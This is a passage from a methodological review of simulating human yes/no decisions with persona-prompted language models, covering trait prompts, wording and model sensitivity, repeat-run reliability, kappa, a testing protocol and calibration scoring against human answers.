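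For conscientiousness, neither extreme differed significantly from the version without a personality. The paper does not test the extremes against each other, but its averages and spreads allow a rough check. In Llama, the most conscientious teachers went about six levels further than the least conscientious (25.3 against 19.1), the same direction as in humans. With 50 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. In the other two models the gap was less than one level, so this is weak evidence of a human-like effect.

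The comparison with people is also limited because each human benchmark comes from a single study. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and even two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart reacted differently. The newer one gave fewer shocks and responded more strongly to the "most agreeable" persona.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

Zakazov and colleagues also gave the models a 300-item personality questionnaire, and the scores followed the assigned traits in every model, so the questionnaire would not have revealed these reversals. A persona described as very open scored as very open but rejected offers that open people tend to accept.

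The likely reason is that a questionnaire item and a trait adjective share much of their meaning. If the prompt describes someone as "extremely helpful", the model can agree with "I like to help others" without knowing how helpful people behave. It needs that knowledge to decide whether to accept an offer of two dollars out of ten, because neither the persona nor the question mentions fairness, pride or the need for money. A questionnaire therefore tests whether the model uses the description, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a good simulation.

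Questionnaire scores can also be unstable. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave 25 open models two questionnaires in 250 different question orders, at temperature 0. Changing only the order shifted the answers. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of answers to the same question exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale. A Buddhist monk persona gave steadier answers than the default assistant, while a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia gave more variable ones.

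Models have trouble expressing some traits consistently. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, had five open models answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and hold conversations in assigned personas. The models expressed antagonism, neuroticism and low conscientiousness less consistently than the opposite traits, which Reusens and colleagues attribute to a pull towards socially desirable answers. A simulated population may therefore contain too few people who act careless or quarrelsome, even if the researcher assigns those traits in the right proportions.

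### Effects on unrelated choices

Suppose a researcher simulates Denise twice, once as a risk-taker and once as a cautious person, and treats any difference in her answers as the effect of risk tolerance. This is valid only if nothing else about Denise changes. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this assumption with pairs of choices. In one example, a sales manager chooses between a region with variable sales and one with stable sales, which should depend on attitude to risk. The same person then chooses between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one with the same price and fit, which should not depend on attitude to risk.

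When the prompt didn't specify the person's taste in colour, changing the risk trait also changed the choice of colour in all 13 models in the first tests, eight of them commercial. This is not necessarily a fault, since risk-takers might really like brighter colours. The researchers therefore added a sentence that gave the person a preference for vivid or muted colours in one condition and no consistent preference in another.

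They measured the unwanted effect as

S = |P(tangerine, risk-taker) − P(tangerine, cautious person)|

and counted a shift when S exceeded 0.15, or 15 percentage points. A person with no leaning does not have to choose each colour half the time. The share only has to stay the same when the risk trait changes.

When the persona description stated a colour preference, the choice shifted in at most 3.6% of 477 test cases in each of five open models. When it stated "no preference", the choice shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of cases, depending on the model. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. The gap also appeared when the trait was patience and the unrelated choice was a sound or a page layout. It was less consistent across models when the choice was between equally strong reds and blues. In that test, the choice hardly shifted in two models but shifted on more than four-fifths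 of the items in two others.

The gap is consistent with close decisions being easier to change, because a stated preference gives one option a large lead and "no preference" does not. Stating a preference doesn't solve the problem in general, because it gives the simulated person a taste the researcher did not want. In one model, stating one of the two possible preferences also reduced the main trait's intended effect to 82% of its normal size.

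The effect can distort an experiment's main result. In 60 investment choices, the researchers put colour labels on the brochures of a volatile fund and a stable one. The prompts said that the colours were random and that the investor had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid label, risk-takers chose it 95.0 percentage points more often than cautious investors did, averaged across five models. When the labels were swapped, the difference was 69.5 points. This 25.5-point gap came from three of the models, while the other two showed little or none. Two of those three correctly answered at least 97% of the time that the investor had no colour preference, so checking that a model has understood the persona does not rule out the problem.

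Ren and colleagues also traced the influence to the point where the model processes the two options. There, a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on earlier parts of the prompt, including the risk trait. Blocking this access cut the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%. But the trait's intended effect depends on the same access, and blocking all of it left only 3% of that effect. Even with longer life stories, 40.5% to 71.1% of the test cases shifted.

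The study had no human data, so these results show how well the model followed the prompt, not whether its answers match people's. A person with no colour preference might well answer based on a taste for excitement. A researcher who needs to hold colour constant still has a problem, and the safest solution is to ask the question without incidental cues such as coloured labels.

Assigning a job to a simulated person can also lead a model to express a consistent mood. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with an entropy score that is 0 when every reply expresses the same characteristic and 1 when the replies are evenly split. When Llama-3.3-70B played people with assigned jobs, its score for happiness was 0.05, about as low as when the researchers assigned happiness or sadness directly (0.07). The researchers attributed such effects to stereotypes and to the models' defaults. A default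 would matter less for comparisons between jobs because it would affect all of them alike.

Comparisons between personas can also depend on the format of the question. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) had five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions as 41 personas, such as a biologist, a religious person or a young person. They repeated this in 48 settings that combined four persona formats, four question formats and three temperatures. Question format caused more instability than temperature did, and the best and worst personas for a task changed between settings.

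Stable averages concealed much of this variation. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, two randomly chosen settings differed by only 1.6 points in average accuracy. Yet of the questions that a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only about 47% correctly in all 48. This standard is strict, since a single miss fails it, and most of the questions tested knowledge rather than personal choice. Still, the overall share of "yes" answers in a yes/no survey could similarly stay the same while the personas giving them change.

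### The same person in different words

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, varied only how the prompt introduced the simulated person. They derived three ways to assign a role from the prompts in 47 earlier papers: directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or as an interview in which the person has already answered questions about themselves. They combined each of these with three ways to signal gender and ethnicity: a surname and title, a plain description, or category labels like those in a dataset. They used the resulting nine formats to prompt five open models to answer 100 multiple-choice opinion questions and write self-descriptions.

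On the opinion questions, the wording made a modest difference. For OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to the human answers, the average distance from the matching US group's answers was 0.14 with direct and third-person prompts. The interview format lowered it to 0.12, but only when the prompt stated the person's group explicitly. When the prompt used a name instead, the distance was 0.14 in all three formats. Random answers would have scored 0.25, so this model's answers reflected the groups' opinions to some extent even in the weakest format.

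The choice of model mattered more. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers on this measure. In 88% of cases, the Llama model gave a single option a probability above 0.999, while real groups rarely agree that closely. Llama was good at identifying the majority opinion, so its recorded choices would look better than its probabilities.

The format had large effects on the self-descriptions. When the prompt read "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a similar phrase for a man or nonbinary person, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of the replies in a language other than English. When the prompt used a surname instead, it wrote all of them in English. Names and interviews also reduced stereotyped vocabulary in all five models. But the models sometimes took surnames common among Black Americans to mean that the person lived in France. In the epidemic model, changing the names had made no measurable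 difference to how many people went out, so the effect of a name depends on the task.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, compared two ways of describing real people to models that answered yes/no questions for them. They had 65 survey facts about each of 522 Koreans in their thirties, covering income, education, family background and experience with the arts. The people had said whether they would attend a concert and an art exhibition, first at the regular price and then at a price they chose. Three models answered for each person in Korean at temperature 0, from either a structured list of the facts or a life story containing the same facts.

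| Model | Single yes/no answers correct, list / story | Both concert answers correct, list / story | Both exhibition answers correct, list / story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% / 66% | 46% / 53% | 44% / 42% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 68% / 67% | 55% / 52% | 43% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68% / 67% | 46% / 53% | 40% / 46% |

The first column averages the four yes/no questions. Choi and colleagues conclude that the list works better, mainly because the models more often got every item right with it. GPT-4o did so for 4.0% of people (21) with the list and 0.2% (one) with the story. But getting every item right also requires correct answers to questions about exact prices and reasons. On the yes/no answers alone, the list is ahead by at most three points, and in three of the six comparisons the models more often get both answers right with the story. These results give no clear reason to prefer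 either format for a yes/no decision.

The accuracy figures also need comparing with a baseline, because always giving the majority's answer can match many people's answers without any persona. The models did somewhat better at group level. With the list, 72% to 86% of the personal characteristics shifted the simulated decisions in the same direction as the real ones.

Supplying the person's past answers helped more than rewriting the biography. When Choi and colleagues replaced a model's own earlier replies with the person's real ones, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting whether the person would attend at a self-chosen price rose from 57% to 71% for the concert and from 68% to 76% for the exhibition. Part of that gain comes from simple inference, since someone who would pay the regular price would presumably also attend if they could set their own. Qwen's accuracy on the same questions rose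 by less than two points.

### Trait words as instructions

Developers train chat models to do what the prompt asks, and a persona is part of the prompt. "You are cautious" could be read as a description of a person's average behaviour or as an instruction to be cautious in the present decision. Suppose that during an epidemic 60% of cautious people and 40% of other people stay at home. A model that treats the description as an instruction might keep 98% of the cautious personas at home and 5% of the others. It would get the direction of the difference right but exaggerate its size from 20 percentage points to 93.

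Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, separated the two readings by writing the same persona in two versions, one with rules of conduct and one with traits alone. They simulated a hospital department that discussed 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. The medical evidence was identical in every run, and only the personas of the chair and the deputy changed. The chair could choose to operate now, order more tests, treat without surgery, or put off the decision.

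The rules required an autocratic chair to decide quickly and an avoidant one to shift the decision onto the family. The trait version described motives, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, or a fear of complaints. It could not contain words like "operate", "test", "family" or "delay".

| Behaviour | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic chair operates now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
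| Autocratic chair includes a fallback plan | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant chair operates now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Avoidant chair involves the family in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

When the prompt gave only personality traits, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect on the choice to operate now, and the avoidant persona kept 76%, so the models, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did more than carry out named actions. But they dropped the fallback plan or handed the decision to the family only when the prompt asked them to. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress behaviour that breaks medical norms. The models also didn't always follow instructions. The rules told the avoidant chair to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose that in only 3% of runs and ordered more tests in 95%.

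In *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a social network of 500 Americans. They wrote the political personas by turning answers to a national election survey into statements. For example, a very warm rating of a politician became "You love" followed by the politician's name. After reposting a message, a simulated user decided whether to follow the message's author.

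With the full personas, almost nobody followed a supporter of the other party. On the real Twitter, 20% to 33% of such links crossed party lines. The researchers then removed parts of the personas and measured

E-I index = (links between parties − links within parties) / (all links)

The index is −1 when all links stay within a party, and the real figures correspond to about −0.6 to −0.34. Removing the lists of loved and hated groups together with the party label raised the index significantly, and removing the past vote raised it further. Deleting the same statements only from the users' public profiles made no significant difference.

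Michailidis and Santos conclude that the model treated the statements as instructions. That would explain the near-total separation under the full personas, but the removals do not prove it. Users with no stated party have less reason to favour one, so links between parties should increase even in a faithful simulation.

A concrete description can still be useful when an agent has to behave consistently across tasks. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, found that the story around a task can affect a model's actions more than its persona does. Descriptions of concrete actions, such as "prioritize reading documents", carried over between stories better than general ones like "be thorough". But the closer a description comes to naming the action, the less a simulated respondent's answer shows about how the person described would decide.

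### When more detail helps

Extra detail improves a simulation if it is relevant to the decision and the model can use it. *HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) created 11 fictional characters with different Big Five profiles and 1,000 memories each. Sixteen models had to choose which of four responses fitted a character in a situation. Given only the character's occupation, they were right 25% to 29% of the time, about as often as random guessing. With a selection of relevant memories, accuracy rose to between 32% and 65%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and reached 78% when it also received the character's personality profile.

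Memories from a different character in the same situation pushed accuracy below the level of guessing, so the gain did not come from a richer prompt alone. On a subset of the test, four psychology students were right 81% of the time, while the best model reached 64%. However, the correct answers were expert judgments about fictional people, and the wrong options were other characters' responses. The results show that models can infer a personality from experiences, but this does not guarantee that they can predict what a real person would do.

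Across the models and the ways of selecting memories, accuracy averaged 58% for the highly conscientious character and 28% for the one with low conscientiousness. Reusens and colleagues had found the same trait hard for models to express, so a longer life story may not be enough to simulate a careless person.

Additional facts can also make a simulation less accurate if the model gives them too much weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to human responders in the ultimatum game with six traits than with 21, and Kitadai and colleagues suspect that it applied the longer list too literally and rejected too many offers. GPT-4o and Claude did better with all 21, so the right amount of detail depends on the model. A researcher can check for this problem by removing one line of the description at a time and asking the question again. If deleting "dislike sudden change" turns Denise's "no" into a "yes"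 on nearly every run, while deleting any other line hardly matters, her simulated answer depends mostly on that phrase.

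## Repeat runs and tests of the researcher's own choices

Deleting a line from Denise's description and asking again is informative only if the researcher knows how often her answer changes when nothing is deleted. Many studies do not measure this. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), for example, collected one answer per person and question, and notes that it did not estimate how answers vary across runs or paraphrases.

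### Agreement, flips and kappa

Repeat agreement is the share of pairs of runs in which the same prompt produces the same answer. If a persona says "yes" with probability p, two independent runs agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If the probability p of a "yes" is 0.6, two independent runs give the same answer 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). A model that says "yes" 98% of the time, whatever the persona, agrees with itself on about 96% of repeats. High agreement may therefore mean only that the model gives one answer much more often than the other.

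Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that would remain if the answers were shuffled among the personas:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

| Chance of "yes" | Two runs agree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every persona | 52% | 0 |
| 98% for every persona | 96% | 0 |
| 98% for half the personas, 2% for the rest | 96% | 0.92 |

A kappa of zero in the second row means that the model does not distinguish between the personas, so there are no stable differences to measure. It doesn't mean that the answers are noisy. A researcher needs the share of "yes", the repeat agreement and kappa together to tell these cases apart.

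Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same pattern in real output. They built 1,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey and asked GPT-5-mini 15 attitude questions three times each, in separate calls. Two runs gave exactly the same answer 70.5% of the time. They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in answers that comes from stable differences between personas. For yes/no answers, it nearly equals kappa.

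| Question | Two runs agree | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics | 92.1% | 0.645 |
| Reducing income differences | 90.0% | 0.857 |
| Personal responsibility for the climate | 62.2% | 0.947 |

The question about interest in politics had the highest agreement of the 15 questions but the lowest intraclass correlation, because the model described 88.6% of the personas as "quite interested". These questions had several possible answers, and exact agreement also falls as the number of options grows. Agreement can therefore most easily overstate reliability on yes/no questions, which have only two options.

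The flip rate, the share of answers that change between two prompts, also needs a baseline. Suppose a rewording lowers Denise's chance of accepting the job from 60% to 40%. Two runs of the original prompt differ 48% of the time, and one run of each wording differs 52% of the time, so a 20-point drop in her chance of accepting adds only four points to the flip rate. Counting flips by direction, as *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) does for factual and mathematical questions, shows the change more clearly. Denise moves from "yes" to "no" in 36% of the pairs and from "no" to "yes" in 16%, and the difference equals the 20-point drop.

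That study also counts how often a set of paraphrases produces at least two different answers. This measure rises with the number of paraphrases even if wording has no effect. With ten paraphrases and a constant 98% chance of "yes" on each, 18% of sets will contain both answers.

An average flip rate can hide large differences between questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models compared pairs of texts, and about 14% of verdicts changed on an identical rerun. On one question the rate was 56%. The paper calls this worse than an even split, but an even split can produce that rate in a small number of runs. If ten runs give five verdicts each way, 25 of the 45 possible pairs of runs differ, or 56%.

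Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often a user's objection changes a model's answer. As a baseline for each replay, they used a matched one from which they had deleted the objection. The effects were several times larger when the model was close to undecided.

### Dividing the variation among persona, wording, model and chance

Repeating one prompt measures only the random variation between runs. Psychologists call agreement across repeats test-retest reliability, and agreement across equivalent wordings parallel-forms reliability. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), Lin recommends testing both, even at temperature 0. A low temperature makes repeats agree, but it doesn't remove the variation that comes from the researcher's choice of wording or model.

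Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, separated these sources for simulated yes/no decisions. They created 100 shoppers, each with an age, gender, occupation, income bracket and marital status, and told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No". Each shopper read a customer's remark, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and said whether they would be interested in the product. There were 50 wordings of the remark for sneakers and 25 for boots. With 20 runs of every combination on ten Mistral and Qwen models, the experiment took 1.5 million calls. Their model of the answers is

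log-odds of "yes" = persona + wording + reaction of this persona to this wording

and each run is then a random draw with that probability. The wording term shifts all personas in the same direction. In the nine models for which the researchers could estimate it, it made up between 9% and 48% of the variation due to wording.

For the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, their estimates imply the shared shift has a standard deviation of about 1.06 in log-odds. A shift of that size raises a shopper's chance of saying "yes" from 50% to 74%. Some of this variation may come from real differences in meaning, since the 50 sneaker remarks include "running shoes" and "athletic footwear".

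A shared shift causes too many false positives in ordinary significance tests. The sign test, for example, counts how many personas prefer one message and assumes the personas are independent. Helm and Priebe split the sneaker wordings into two halves and compared them. Both halves described the same product, so a test at the 5% level should have found a difference about 5% of the time. With 50 personas, the sign test found a difference in 50% to 70% of samples for most models. Adding personas made the problem worse.

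Their alternative treats the wording as the unit of analysis. For each wording, it averages the difference between the two messages over all personas. It then compares the overall difference with those produced by randomly swapping the labels "A" and "B" within wordings. This kept false positives near 5%. An exact test needs at least six wordings to reach the 5% level. With five, there are only 32 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six, the minimum is 0.031.

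The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed number of calls. Suppose 1,000 personas each have a 60% chance of "yes", and rewording the question typically moves the share for all of them by 8 points. With M wordings and R runs of each, the standard error of the overall share is roughly the square root of

0.08² / M + 0.24 / (1,000 × M × R)

With 20,000 calls, twenty runs of one wording give a standard error of 8.0 points, while one run of each of twenty wordings gives 1.8 points. Using more wordings and fewer runs also worked better in Helm and Priebe's data. With 50 personas and the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model, their test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples with five wordings and 20 runs, and in all samples with 20 wordings and five runs. The test's low resolution at five wordings explains part of that gap.

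Each source's share of the variation depends on what the researcher varies. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in self-ratings, chance for 6.8%, wording for 0.5% and the choice of model for 0.3%. But the comparison included a default condition with no explicit persona, which widens the differences between conditions and so raises the persona's share.

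*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports almost the opposite result for a task without personas. Three models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, and Messing split the uncertainty in the overall share of safe replies by source. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, and disagreement between judges about particular replies another 16.7%. Wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%, but its effect differed between judges, which added 12.4%. A researcher who had tested the wording on the average of all three judges would have missed most of its influence.

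The choice of model can reverse a conclusion. In the shoe experiment, answers from the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model favored sneakers, while those from the Qwen model of the same size favored boots. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses artificial data, treats such differences as part of the result if the study is only about the chosen models, and as error if the claim is about language models in general. With three or four models, the estimate of that error is very imprecise.

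### Hundreds of defensible configurations

Before simulating anyone, a researcher has to choose the model, the temperature, the persona's contents and the layout of the prompt. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices change the conclusion. The human data came from 85 people who had completed a six-item scale on whether people get what they deserve and a two-item scale on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 in 252 configurations, which combined nine models with different temperatures or reasoning settings, three amounts of demographic information and three ways of dividing the questions among prompts.

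The two scales had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, but among the simulated ones it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the configuration. No configuration was generally good, because those that ranked individuals well did not reliably reproduce the spread of answers or the correlation.

The human correlation is also uncertain. When Cummins used one half of the 85 people to predict the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulations. A typical simulation was therefore about as far from the human data as one small group of people was from another. This uncertainty doesn't explain why the simulations differed from each other, because they all had the same 85 people as their targets. Chance in the models' answers explains some of the spread, since a correlation near zero in 85 cases has a standard error of about 0.11. But the correlations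 from the 31 usable configurations at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 0.37, more than three times as large.

Cummins's second study revisited a well-known 2023 paper by Argyle and colleagues, who had used GPT-3 to predict withheld answers to a US election survey from each respondent's other answers. To test whether the predictions preserved the associations between variables, such as the link between party and vote, Cummins calculated the strength of every pairwise association in the human and the simulated data and correlated the two lists. For the original simulation, the correlation was r = 0.72.

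Cummins tested 66 configurations on 500 of the survey's respondents. Only 53 produced enough usable answers to be included, mainly because some models refused to guess a person's gender, age or race. Across those 53, the score ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The 0.84 is less reliable because it must come from fewer than 100 complete respondents; the maximum among configurations with at least 100 was 0.78. After Cummins dropped the three sensitive variables, all 66 configurations were usable and the range widened to 0.01 to 0.86.

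Most of these questions were not yes/no items. Both scales in the first study used ratings, and only a few variables in the second, such as whether the person had voted, have two natural answers. The effect sizes therefore do not carry over to a binary decision like Denise's. The researcher's choices still multiply, though, and a yes/no question adds more, such as whether to reverse the question or the order of the answers. Testing both versions of each would turn the 252 configurations into 1,008.

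### Two prompts in the same batch

A comparison of prompts can also go wrong because the answers are not independent. *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes* (Harada, 2026) is a small study of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was given fictional people with an illness and chose what each would do next from ten actions, ranging from waiting to calling an ambulance. The study compared two prompts, one that described the person in a short paragraph and one that listed the same facts as key–value pairs.

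In a pilot with 40 combinations of person and illness, Harada ran both prompts in the same batch, and they produced the same action in all 40. But when Harada repeated each prompt three times, on average only 62% of the runs gave the most common action, so two independent prompts should have produced different actions at least sometimes. The model probably generated the later answers with the earlier ones in its context and copied them, so the match doesn't show that the format of the persona makes no difference.

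Harada then ran the two prompts in isolation three times on 24 combinations. The prompts disagreed in 0%, 8.3% and 45.8% of cases, respectively. The rate varied so much between runs that a single comparison is nearly worthless as evidence. This applies to Harada's finding of 8.3% disagreement for mild illnesses and 41.7% for alarming ones, which rests on one comparison for each.

A later rerun used separate requests, recorded settings and eight to ten repeats. Disagreement between the prompts rose to 79–82% at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Harada reads this as high prompt sensitivity, but the study doesn't report how often two runs of the same prompt disagreed. The repeats allow a rough estimate. At temperature 1, the most common action accounted for an average of about 39% of the paragraph prompt's runs on the first set of cases. If every case matched that average, two runs of this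 prompt would disagree 64% to 80% of the time, so random variation between runs could explain nearly all of the 82%.

At temperature 0 the most common action accounted for 56% of runs, so two runs would disagree 49% to 67% of the time by chance. The observed disagreement was 82%, so the format probably mattered, but much less than the headline number suggests. Runs can also disagree in more ways with ten possible actions than with "yes" and "no", where two runs of an undecided persona differ only half the time.

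### Repeating the survey in later weeks

Repeating a study in one afternoon is weak evidence that it would give the same result a month later. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran one survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, according to their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), in *Consistently Wrong*). They collected three human samples and generated 21 synthetic ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, totalling 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

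| How the sample was produced | Average pass rate for consistency between waves |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, all respondents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Synthetic, diverse personas first, then expanded | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

The best synthetic method was about as repeatable as surveying people again, but its agreement with people did not improve correspondingly. Average alignment with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly repeatable, but relations between variables, which researchers often want to know, were much less so.

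Three weeks is also a short test for hosted models, which run on a company's servers and can change without notice. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), such changes are not always improvements, and studies of synthetic respondents usually report only one version per model. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Bisbee and colleagues that the same prompt could give considerably different synthetic answers at different times. One order effect in yes/no answers also roughly halved between Huang's June and August runs of Sonnet 4.6.

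Suchecki and Florès show how to check for such drift. When they asked 1,000 of their personas the same questions again in a later experiment, 69.9% of the answers matched the original ones. Back-to-back repeats agreed at nearly the same rate, 70.5%, so there is no sign of drift. Without that baseline, a reader might mistake the 30% of answers that differed for a change in the model.

### A test protocol

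These studies support a fairly definite procedure for anyone who wants to report a simulated yes/no decision.

1. Before collecting answers, register the question, the models, the wordings, the rule for unreadable replies, the analysis and the smallest difference that would matter. Messing cites a study of text labelling in which a deliberate choice of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of significant effects.
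2. Write at least six equivalent wordings, and preferably ten or more. Kishore advises that two experts confirm their equivalence beforehand.
3. Ask each wording in its original and reversed form, with the answers in both orders.
4. Send every question as a separate call with no earlier answers in view. Tosato and colleagues found that keeping the conversation history made models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent.
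5. Repeat every prompt at least a few times, to establish how often answers differ by chance.
6. Use a dated model version where the provider offers one, or an open model whose files can be archived. Save the raw replies, and rerun part of the study at the end to check for drift.
7. Report the share of "yes" for every version of the prompt and every model, including the versions that failed. A single average conceals the spread.

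If human data are available, the researcher should choose a configuration on one part and test it on another. Cummins tried this with both studies. For the psychological scales, the configuration that best matched the human correlation in the first half of the data missed it by 0.003 there and by 0.381 in the second half. Forty-odd people are far too few to choose among hundreds of configurations. With the larger election survey, the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

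### What the protocol costs and what it cannot cover

With 200 personas, eight wordings, two directions, two answer orders and three runs, the protocol takes 19,200 calls per model. That would cost roughly $8 at the price Williams and Hosseinichimeh paid in 2023, about $2 for 5,000 decisions. Models that always reason before answering cost more, but for a simple survey the larger expense is the time people spend writing and checking the wordings.

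Testing different versions of the prompt costs more in a simulation with feedback, because each version needs whole runs of the town. Ten runs of each of the 32 versions would cost about $640 and take 640 hours if done one after another. Such a study can test all versions on single decisions first and run the full simulation only with those that differ most. Messing's projections also suggest stopping short of the complete design. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while the complete design, at 120 times the cost, removed only another 5%.

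A more basic objection is that no finite set of wordings covers every prompt a researcher might have written. Cummins makes a version of it, noting that prompts can vary along a nearly infinite number of dimensions. The usual reply, which Messing and Kishore both adopt, is to treat the tested wordings as a sample from a larger set, much as survey researchers treat respondents. If ten randomly drawn wordings all lead to the same conclusion, up to 26% of the wordings in the larger set could still lead to a different one, at 95% confidence. That limit falls to about 10% with 30 wordings and to 5% with 59.

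This reply depends on how well the set of prompts is defined. Nobody draws prompts at random from all possible prompts. Helm and Priebe had a Mistral model write and check their paraphrases, so their results extend most safely to the kind of sentence that model tends to produce. A result will look too robust if the paraphrases are nearly identical, and too fragile if they change the meaning. More runs of the epidemic model cannot settle whether "learns" belongs in the same set as "knows".

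## Comparisons with what people actually answer and do

Rewording and repeating a question shows how far a model agrees with itself. To learn whether its answers resemble people's, a researcher needs human answers to the same question and has to decide what should match. There are four common targets:

1. The individual's answer: does the simulated Denise decide as the real one does?
2. The group's share of "yes".
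3. Differences between groups, such as people in small towns and people in cities.
4. The effect of a treatment, meaning a deliberate change such as a larger raise. Researchers measure it by comparing answers with and without the change.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Half of a sample lives in cities and half in small towns. When offered a new job that pays 10% more, 70% of the city people and 50% of the town people accept. Doubling the raise increases acceptance by 15 percentage points. The table compares these people with four imaginary models, each of which gives one recorded answer per person.

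| | Individuals matched | Share of "yes" | City minus town | Effect of the larger raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 60% | 20 points | +15 points |
| Model A: always "yes" | 60% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Model B: ignores where people live | 52% | 60% | 0 | +15 |
| Model C: exaggerates where people live | 58% | 60% | 60 | 0 |
| Model D: too reluctant | 48% | 30% | 20 | +15 |

Model A matches the most individuals but fails on everything else. Model D matches the fewest, yet it would be useful to an employer who only wants to know the effect of a larger raise. If a study reports "accuracy" without saying what the model was meant to predict, it could be describing either one.

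### Scoring a probability against a yes or no

When a model gives a probability instead of a single answer, researchers often use the Brier score. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of "yes" and y is 1 if the person said "yes" and 0 if not. Zero is a perfect score. If 60% of people say "yes", a model that always says "yes" with certainty is right 60% of the time and scores

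0.6 × (1 − 1)² + 0.4 × (1 − 0)² = 0.40

while a constant forecast of 60% scores

0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

Neither model's output varies from person to person, but the second scores better because it expresses uncertainty. A third model might answer "yes" for a random 60% of the personas and "no" for the rest. It matches the group's share of "yes" answers but has the worst score of the three, 0.48, because its answers are wrong for 48% of the people. Scoring single sampled answers therefore worsens a model's score because of the random draw, so researchers should score the probability or the average of many runs instead.

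A calibration curve shows where a model's probabilities are too high or too low. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, such as 70% to 80%, and plots each bin's average prediction against the share of people in that bin who said "yes". If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If they lie below it at the high end and above it at the low end, the model's probabilities are too extreme. A model that predicts 60% for everyone produces a single point on the diagonal if 60% of them say "yes", so a perfectly calibrated model may still be unable to tell people apart.

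The Brier score combines both qualities:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast, here 0.24. Calibration error is the average squared distance from the diagonal. Resolution measures how far the human shares in the bins lie from the overall share. If a model correctly gives 80% to one half of the people and 40% to the other, its resolution is 0.04 and its score is 0.20. If it separates the same two halves but gives them 95% and 15%, its calibration error is 0.0425 and its score rises to 0.2425. It exaggerates a real difference between people so much that it scores no better than the constant forecast.

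### Predicting one person's answer

Simple baselines are hard to beat at predicting individual answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a lookup that predicts answers from a person's demographic group. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time and a logistic regression 62.2%. Two of the language models tied with the lookup and the other two did worse, one of them reaching only 49.6%. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, all four models were 13.9 to 21.8 points below the lookup when they gave a single answer.

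Comparing the models with a lookup or a regression is a fair test of how well the models predict individuals' answers, but it is less fair as a guide to practice because both methods need human answers to the same question. Researchers often use simulations because they don't have those answers.

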